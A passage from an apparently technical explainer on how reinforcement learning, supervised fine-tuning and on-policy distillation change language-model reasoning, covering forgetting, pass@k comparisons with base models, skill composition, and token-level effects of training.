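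The teacher also has to suit the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on reasoning chains from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen student beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA Diamond, but the Gemma student got worse on a much wider range of tests.

### What the model forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, either with SFT or with GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. They did dozens of runs with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT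 damaged them, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over problems $q$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid q))\big].$$

In a small image-recognition network, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

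The image task also shows why reinforcement learning changes a model less than SFT does. The network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it answers "4" half the time, "8" 20% of the time and an odd digit 30% of the time. Rewarding every even answer equally can remove the odd answers and keep "4" and "8" in the same ratio, at 71% and 29%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is then $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$, the smallest possible for a network that is always right. Training on an SFT set that labels every even picture "8" would also produce perfect accuracy, but the divergence would be $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$.

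If the starting model solves a problem with probability $p$, the nearest model that always solves it is at a distance of $-\log p$. That distance is 4.6 for a problem with a 1% success rate, so reinforcement learning also has to move a model a long way on hard problems. The distance here is the divergence of the new model from the old, the reverse of the formula above. In the image task, this reverse measure predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

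Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation by finding the correct labels that would change the image network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. The results depended on the distribution the model learned rather than the algorithm used to train it.

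Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SFT moved the model furthest and lowered its scores on two sets of arithmetic word problems, while GRPO kept it close to its starting point. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a reinforcement learning model kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model, despite having the larger KL divergence. SFT had concentrated the new behaviour in about 265 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compared with about 295 for reinforcement learning. A model's outputs can evidently change a lot while the mechanisms behind its old skills remain intact, so KL divergence helps predict forgetting but doesn't fully explain it.

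Forgetting under SFT also depends partly on what the training data leaves out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one. SFT on the new behaviour alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. If a fraction of the training examples show the old behaviour, the model keeps it at exactly that fraction.

### Whose text, and what scores it

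SFT and reinforcement learning differ both in who writes the training text and in what scores it. On-policy distillation helps to separate these factors. The learner, or student, writes its own chains, as in reinforcement learning, but a stronger model, the teacher, scores every token. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, a common score for token $o_t$ is

$$\log \pi_T(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

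A token's score is positive if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and negative if the teacher assigns it a lower one. Suppose the student drops the factor of 4 in the AIME problem by writing a token to which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.01. That token scores $\log(0.01/0.3) = -3.4$. The tokens after it may score close to zero, because the teacher's probabilities are conditioned on the student's text, and the teacher might continue from the wrong equation in the same way. GRPO, by contrast, would give every token in the chain the same penalty.

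| Method | Who writes the text | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Someone else | Nothing; every token is a target |
| Imitating the model's own correct chains | The model | The final answer, keeping only correct chains |
| GRPO | The model | The final answer, using correct and wrong chains |
| On-policy distillation | The model | A teacher, at every token |

The last two methods differ mainly in how they score the model's output. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares them on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already imitated a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Verma also cites this saving of about nine tenths. More detailed feedback therefore made learning much faster, although these figures exclude the computation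 used to create the teacher. The student also learns to agree with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong, whereas a verifier can reward a correct answer that the teacher would never have produced.

Shenfeld and colleagues examined the other factor, the source of the text, on the chemistry task. They compared GRPO with a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers, and SFT with a method that also used another model's wrong answers. The two methods that trained on the model's own text changed the model less and preserved more of its earlier ability. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, which contradicts another group's explanation that reinforcement learning preserves earlier ability better because it uses them.

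The model doesn't necessarily have to write the text during training. Hou and colleagues got good results from stored chains when most came from a model closely related to the one they were training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) likewise cites evidence that SFT causes less forgetting when its examples resemble what the model would have written. The source of the text seems to mainly affect what a model retains, while the level of detail in the score seems to mainly affect how quickly it learns.

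### Solutions written by people

These comparisons seldom include human solutions, but Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used them in *Beyond Human Data*. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on either the human solutions that come with the MATH problems or the models' own correct solutions. In one test, they used the same 5,000 or so problems for both, with one solution per problem. Fine-tuning on the models' own solutions worked better.

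This fits the evidence on forgetting, since a model's own solution is closer to what it would already write. But the experiment compared two kinds of imitation and did not include a GRPO run. The human solutions in MATH are also finished explanations, like Technodoggo's.

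## Does the training create new reasoning abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve problems that were beyond it, or by making it succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Both raise the average score, so the average alone doesn't show which one happened. If a base model solves an AIME problem once in 50 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, accuracy on that problem has gone from 2% to 100%, even though the base model could already solve it. Researchers therefore give both models many attempts at each problem and check whether each model solves it at least once.

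### Measuring success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers sample $n$ attempts, with $n \ge k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. Using $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this:

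$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. Each set is a fair trial of $k$ attempts, so averaging over all of them introduces no bias. Suppose two of ten attempts are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain neither correct one, so the estimate is 78%. Putting 0.2 into the first formula would give 67%.

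Which model does better can depend on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each on 5% of its attempts, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would average 50% and the base model 5%. With many attempts, the base model would probably solve both problems, while the trained model would still solve only one.

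| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is ten times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. The trained model would earn more reward if it solved both problems, but it can lose the ability to solve one of them because it uses the same parameters for every problem. If training strongly reinforces a method that works on one problem, the model may start using that method on the other, where the method fails.

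### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the versions of these that Zeng and colleagues trained for *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They also tested the ByteDance team's 32-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues. The tests ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, and the models had up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on others. The study also included two programming models and one that answers mathematical questions about images.

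The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, by nearly 30 points in some cases. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests already had some fine-tuning.

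Comparing which problems each model solved reveals more than comparing their average scores. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

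Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but reduces the range of problems they can solve. They found that distillation widened that range. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1's reasoning chains scored well above its base model at every $k$ they tested.

In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

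| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems improved by only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4. With 128 problems per step, the model went through the training set about 29 times in 450 steps. The growing accuracy gap between training problems and new ones suggests that the model was overfitting to those 2,000 training problems. The experiment is good evidence about long training on a small set of problems, but weaker evidence about long training in general.

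The narrowing is also less consistent than the headline result. After the shorter training, all six algorithms tested scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on a set of 500 MATH problems. On the 821 new problems, three of the six matched or slightly beat it. These differences amount to only a few problems in either direction. By contrast, every trained model's pass@1 was over 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RLVR could still have made the models much more reliable without giving them any new abilities.

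A loss of variety explains only part of the crossing. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues also measured how surprising the trained model's chains were to the base model. They used perplexity, which for a chain of $T$ tokens is

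$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big).$$

A low perplexity means that the model gives the tokens high probabilities on average. On two AIME problems, with 16 chains each, the trained model's chains had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical chains. The team took this as evidence that the base model could already produce such reasoning. But because perplexity is an average, one very unlikely step can have little effect on it. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, changing a single token's probability from near certainty to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The base model could therefore give high probabilities to nearly all the tokens in a chain and still almost never write the step that solves the problem.

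### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At large $k$, a model can also get credit for lucky answers. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. A language model can do better by guessing plausible numbers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right, a measure called CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues compared the ByteDance team's model with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The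 gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

The result didn't extend to every test. On MATH problems and an easier competition, the base model wrote sound solutions within a few attempts, so there was little difference between the models. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics questions and free-form answers, while the model had trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

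They also explain why a reward for the answer alone should favour sound reasoning. Suppose a fraction $p$ of chains are sound. Sound chains reach the right answer with probability $a$ and flawed ones with probability $f$. The average reward is $pa + (1-p)f$. In a large group, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(a-f)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for sound chains, and } \ -\frac{p\,(a-f)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for flawed ones.}$$

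If 30% of chains are sound, and sound chains succeed 90% of the time while flawed chains succeed 10% of the time, the average advantage is +1.18 for sound chains and −0.51 for flawed ones. A flawed chain that reaches the right answer by chance still earns a positive advantage, but training makes flawed chains less common on average as long as sound chains succeed more often ($a > f$). Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to give the right answer. The argument also assumes that the model already writes some sound chains, so it supports the claim that training makes good reasoning more frequent, but it does not show that training creates good reasoning the model lacked.

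Lucky answers can't account for all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. They also read the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, after problems that were easy to guess were removed, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

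The two teams' findings are hard to compare. Yue and colleagues read AIME chains from a 7-billion-parameter model, for only six problems. Wen and colleagues evaluated far more chains, from a larger model, but they used a reasoning model as the judge, and it may have favored chains that spelled out every step. Their manual checks of difficult cases supported its verdicts. Ordinary pass@k therefore probably overstates what base models can do on the AIME, though it isn't clear by how much.

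### Longer training and larger searches

Another response is that researchers in earlier work stopped training too soon, before the model had explored much, and used too few kinds of problem, often from a single subject such as mathematics. The main source of this argument is *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises its finding that long training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. But according to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also reported a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. Longer training may therefore add some abilities while the model loses others.

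This needn't contradict the falling pass@256 in the table above, because that run repeated the same 2,000 problems. New problems of different kinds give a model more chances to use a rare method and make it less likely to settle on one that suits a small set. Other results also depend on the task. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which improved on its starting model's pass@k at values of k up to 1,024, particularly on recent programming problems.

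It is also difficult to prove that a base model can't solve a problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is still a 36% chance that 1,024 attempts will all fail. In principle, it can write any chain of reasoning, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, but they point out that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts. A "new" ability is therefore best understood as one that the base model wouldn't show in any number of attempts a researcher could practically make.

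By that definition, training can produce a new ability from parts the model already has. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution about 35% of the time, although no individual step is new.

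Training couldn't begin with the ten-step problems, because every attempt would fail and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. It could begin with two-step problems, which the base model would solve 1% of the time, and move on to longer ones as the steps became more reliable. Ordinary mathematics tests are poorly suited to detecting this effect. Nobody knows which solutions the base model saw in pretraining, and if it can already solve 23 of 30 problems with enough attempts, few remain on which training could show a new ability.

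### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used artificial tasks to control what the model knew at the start. They taught a model functions that change strings of letters, then tested whether it could apply one function to the result of another. In a blog post about the work, they argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks the base model already does well.

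Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. When the training problems required simple combinations, it learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including ones with more functions than any in training. It could then combine skills from a different task if it already knew the individual skills. Imitation training on the same data produced none of these results. This experiment closely resembles Kong and colleagues' string task, in which practice on three-function problems also helped much more than practice on single functions.

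Practising skills separately also did little to teach models to combine them in other tasks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to update data structures such as lists and search trees. One copy practised single operations, such as inserting 4 into the list [1, 2, 3]. Another practised sequences in which each operation used the result of the last. Practice on sequences improved both, while practice on single operations did little for sequences and almost nothing when the task required the model to work on separate branches and then merge the results.

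The sequence-trained copy got more practice, because both copies had the same number of training steps but each sequence contained several operations. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On the branching task, even the copy trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on complete problems quickly fell to near zero as the problems got larger.

He and colleagues give two reasons why good single steps may not add up to good sequences. Errors accumulate, so a model that is right 99% of the time on each step gets only 74% of 30-step sequences right if its errors are independent. Sequences can also lead to situations that single-step practice rarely covers. The team combines both reasons in a bound:

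$$\Pr(\text{sequence fails}) \le C_T\, \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's error rate on single steps. $C_T$ measures how much more often any situation occurs in a correct $T$-step sequence than in single-step practice. Under ordinary conditions, it is at least $T$. Suppose one situation occurs in every sequence but in only one of 1,000 practice steps. A model that always fails in that situation can have a single-step error rate of 0.1% and still fail every sequence.

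*OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but rarely solved problems that required combining two of them. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

Training on combined problems carries over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, linked so that the answer to the first became a value in the second. On three-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% for one trained on unlinked problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

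The form of a combination matters as well as its length, so a model can learn to combine skills in general and still be weak at particular combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to handle more numbers than it had trained on and to build expressions with new structures. It mastered balanced expressions, such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3), before deeply nested ones, and it remained unreliable on expressions with the nesting on the right, such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 2)).

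### Does the model need an example first?

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about learning to combine skills. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar arithmetic with only 11 numbers, each with a scrambled name. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, which suits working forwards through the operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The fine-tuning examples worked forwards, backwards, or in a mixture of the two.

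After SFT on problems with two to five operations, the researchers applied GRPO to problems with six to nine. These are the scores on the longer problems:

| Reasoning in the SFT examples | Finding the result, before → after GRPO | Finding the start, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

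A model that had seen both methods soon learned which to use for each kind of problem. A model that had seen only one got much better at problems that suited that method, if there was room to improve, but it never worked out the other method. The scores on problems that needed the other method were 11% and 12%, barely above the 9% expected from random guessing. Most rewards on those problems must have gone to chains of reasoning that reached the right answer by luck, so they gave the model little information about what to do differently.

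The team then tried problems with several linked parts. When the SFT data included some two-part examples, GRPO greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, GRPO brought no improvement, although the model could do each part on its own. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result and conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but can't teach that ability from scratch.

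Differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues included simple combinations in their reinforcement learning, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with combinations of three parts. Suppose a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 10% of the time and otherwise makes no mistakes. It solves 10% of two-part problems, 1% of three-part problems and 0.01% of five-part problems. A group of eight attempts then contains at least one real success 57% of the time with two parts, but only 8% with three.

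Lucky answers make this worse in the arithmetic task. If the model guesses among the 11 numbers when it can't solve a problem, a group of eight attempts contains at least one lucky answer about half the time, so rewards for luck would greatly outnumber rewards for solving three parts properly. A correct string is usually much harder to guess. The starting models may also have differed, as Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan and colleagues used a large pretrained model, which might already have learned to combine operations from ordinary text.

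Researchers could help explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model failed by giving it two-part problems during reinforcement learning, with no two-part examples beforehand. If it then learned to solve three-part problems, the original failure came from starting with problems that were too hard. If it still failed, that would strengthen the case that a model needs to imitate some combinations first.

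### Building shortcuts from familiar steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the starting knowledge more tightly by pretraining a small model from scratch only on strings of symbols and the rules for rewriting them. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In the reinforcement learning problems, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular symbol, with a limit of 256 tokens. It earned a reward for reaching the right symbol in the correct format, whether or not each step followed the rules.

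The researchers set the difficulty by how far the ordinary step-by-step solution went over the token limit. At the easiest level it fitted, and each further level required one more step than the one before. The base model had 1,024 attempts at 16 problems per level:

| Difficulty level | Steps beyond the limit | Base model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25% |
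| 4 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% |

After GRPO, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only the first three levels. It had learned shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". None of these shortcuts had appeared in pretraining, where every step applied a single rule. They began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than ordinary steps by about 12,500. The model kept reusing shortcuts it had found earlier, so its success didn't depend on a new lucky discovery each time.

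A copy of the model trained to imitate its own correct attempts improved faster at first, then stopped progressing. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules. Imitation reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including an invalid step that did no harm. GRPO adjusts the likelihood of a step in proportion to the share of successful attempts that contain it minus the share of failed attempts that do. If an invalid step appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, the difference is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely, whereas imitating the successes can make it more likely.

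The shortcuts still depended on pretraining, because the model had to see shortening steps in sequence before reinforcement learning could compress them. When the pretraining text contained few runs of consecutive shortening steps, shortcuts never became established, even in a control experiment that kept the total number of shortening steps the same. This supports Krishnamurthy and colleagues' view that earlier training must supply some experience of combining steps, and Yuan and colleagues' claim that the resulting ability can be practically absent from the starting model.

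Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and simplified logic circuits. The SFT examples taught the model to remove one component at a time and included none of the shortcuts that the researchers later studied. On four sets of 40 problems whose ordinary solutions exceeded the token limit, this model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the four sets, from easiest to hardest, within 16 attempts. Every solution used at least one valid shortcut. In seven of nine cases, the model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, simplifying "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to "X".

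These results are the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than repeat complete solutions that the base model could already produce in practice. But the problems were difficult because of the token limit, and with a higher limit the base model might have solved many of them one step at a time. The experiments show that a model can invent and reuse shorter methods, but not that it can discover an idea that its existing steps couldn't express.

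### Open mathematical problems

Pretraining data can't include published solutions to unsolved problems, as it might for ordinary mathematics tests. A correct proof of an unsolved problem would therefore show that a model can do more than reproduce known solutions.

A reasoning model's success at finding proofs wouldn't show which part of its training made that success possible. The leading American companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to separate the effects of pretraining, imitation of worked proofs, reinforcement learning and the amount of computation spent on each problem. The number of attempts matters especially when a proof checker is available, because the checker can pick out one valid proof from thousands of failures. Given enough tries, a base model that rarely succeeds in a single attempt might find some of the same proofs. To credit reinforcement learning,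 researchers would need to test the model from before that stage with the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

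## Which parts of the reasoning does the training change?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's most probable next token at only a few places in a chain of reasoning, but those changes account for most of the improvement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) measured this by having a base model write most of each solution and using the trained version only where the two disagreed.

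The base model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained a copy with GRPO on the ByteDance team's problems, without SFT, and rewarded only correct final answers. They tested both models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

At each step, both models receive the problem and the text so far. If their most probable next tokens differ, the software writes the trained model's token. If the tokens match, it samples a token from the base model. Both models then continue from the new text.

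| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Hybrid of the two models | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, it did as well as the trained model. For Qwen3-8B, it recovered 89% of the improvement on MATH-500, and for Llama 3.2 3B, 87%.

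The experiment's design makes a high recovery likely. If the software always picked the most probable token where the models agreed, instead of sampling, the hybrid's output would exactly match the trained model's output when that model always picks its most probable token. How rarely the two models' first choices differ is more informative.

Even so, 4% comes to about 250 tokens per solution, and each one affects everything after it. Hybrid solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

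Most of the borrowed tokens look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and another 12% changed the formatting of mathematics. Words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only 2%. The share of tokens that affect the answer may therefore be much lower than 4%, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

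One example shows how a single token can matter. A 2025 AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers $(x, y)$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = (3x+2y)(4x-3y) = 0.$$

One factor gives 67 pairs and the other gives 51, for a total of 118, but both include $(0,0)$, so the correct answer is 117. In one hybrid solution, when the text had reached 118, the base model's most probable next token began a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check that found the overlap. In 16 attempts, the base model alone never answered 117, while the hybrid did so 10 times and the trained model 15 times.

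### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every hybrid solution began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing only this first word on the base model recovered 35% of the improvement. The base model would otherwise usually have started with "To" or "Assistant". "Assistant" looks like a continuation of the chat format, so "Alright" may help partly by getting the base model to start on the problem.

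The 35% figure is rough. Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied from 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

The later replacements added another 5.2 points. To check whether the hybrid did better only because it stopped sampling at uncertain points, the researchers kept the "Alright" opening and used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed. This scored 14.7%, 1.5 points above the opening alone and 3.7 below the hybrid. Most of the 5.2-point gain therefore came from the particular tokens the trained model supplied.

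The trained model produced "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by rule lowered the base model's pass@1 score. One rule inserted it whenever the base model was about to start a heading straight after a formula, and pass@1 fell to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the five most probable next tokens, and pass@1 fell to 6.3%. All 282 solutions with six or more insertions under the second rule were wrong. Some of those solutions were probably already going wrong, which would have made "Wait" more probable, but this is a weaker explanation for the fall in the overall score.

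Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has. The results for "Wait" fit this view, since the word appeared in successful solutions when the trained model placed it, but inserting it by a fixed rule did harm. However, the hybrid also used many other words from the trained model, so its success doesn't show that timing was the main cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest a better test, in which only the reflective words would come from the trained model and the result would be compared with that of a rule that inserts them equally often.

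Even a well-timed "Wait" doesn't always lead to a correct answer. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a borrowed "Wait" led to a correct doubt about an assumption, but the solution still relied on that assumption and got the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which suppressing such words made solutions shorter but no less accurate. Counting reflective words, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, is therefore a poor way to measure improvement in reasoning.

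### Uncertain tokens and the loss of entropy

The places where training has the most effect are usually those where the base model is uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the entropy of its next-token distribution is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is 0.08 bits if one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly affects a minority of tokens with high entropy.

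Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They marked the 10% of positions where the two models' distributions differed most in KL divergence. If we pick a marked and an unmarked position at random, the base model's entropy is higher at the marked one about 95% of the time. But the base model's score didn't improve when it sampled again at such positions with a preference for more probable text, so its uncertainty indicates where the choice of token matters but not which token to write.

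Training also lowers entropy, sometimes sharply, an effect studied in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Continuations that are already common and lead to correct answers tend to gain probability fastest, so the others become rarer. If training changes the probabilities of two continuations from 60% and 40% to 95% and 5%, the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.29 bits, and the chance that a group of eight chains contains the less common one falls from 98% to 34%.

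In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, variety fell much more in the openings of solutions than in their final answers. Among 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2. For final answers, the averages were 9.4 and 8.0. The hybrid came between the two models on both measures.

The hybrid's extra variety seems to help when it has many attempts. These are its scores in a separate, larger run:

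| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the trained model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain, with an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. Combining the models within a solution worked better than choosing one at random for each whole solution. Random choice, with a 92% chance of the trained model, gave almost the same pass@1 as the hybrid but a pass@256 of only 61.5%.

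Zhang and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. The hybrid runs both models for every token, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal computation. The result also doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model could never produce, or that the loss of variety caused the trained model's lower score. The test checks only final answers, so lucky guesses count as correct, as in other pass@k comparisons. Still, the trained model's token choices helped solve more problems when the base model wrote the rest, so its pass@256 score doesn't fully measure what it learned.

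### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which aims to choose a chain $x$ with probability proportional to

$$p(x)^\alpha,$$

where $p(x)$ is its probability under the base model. They set $\alpha$ to 4, so a chain that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

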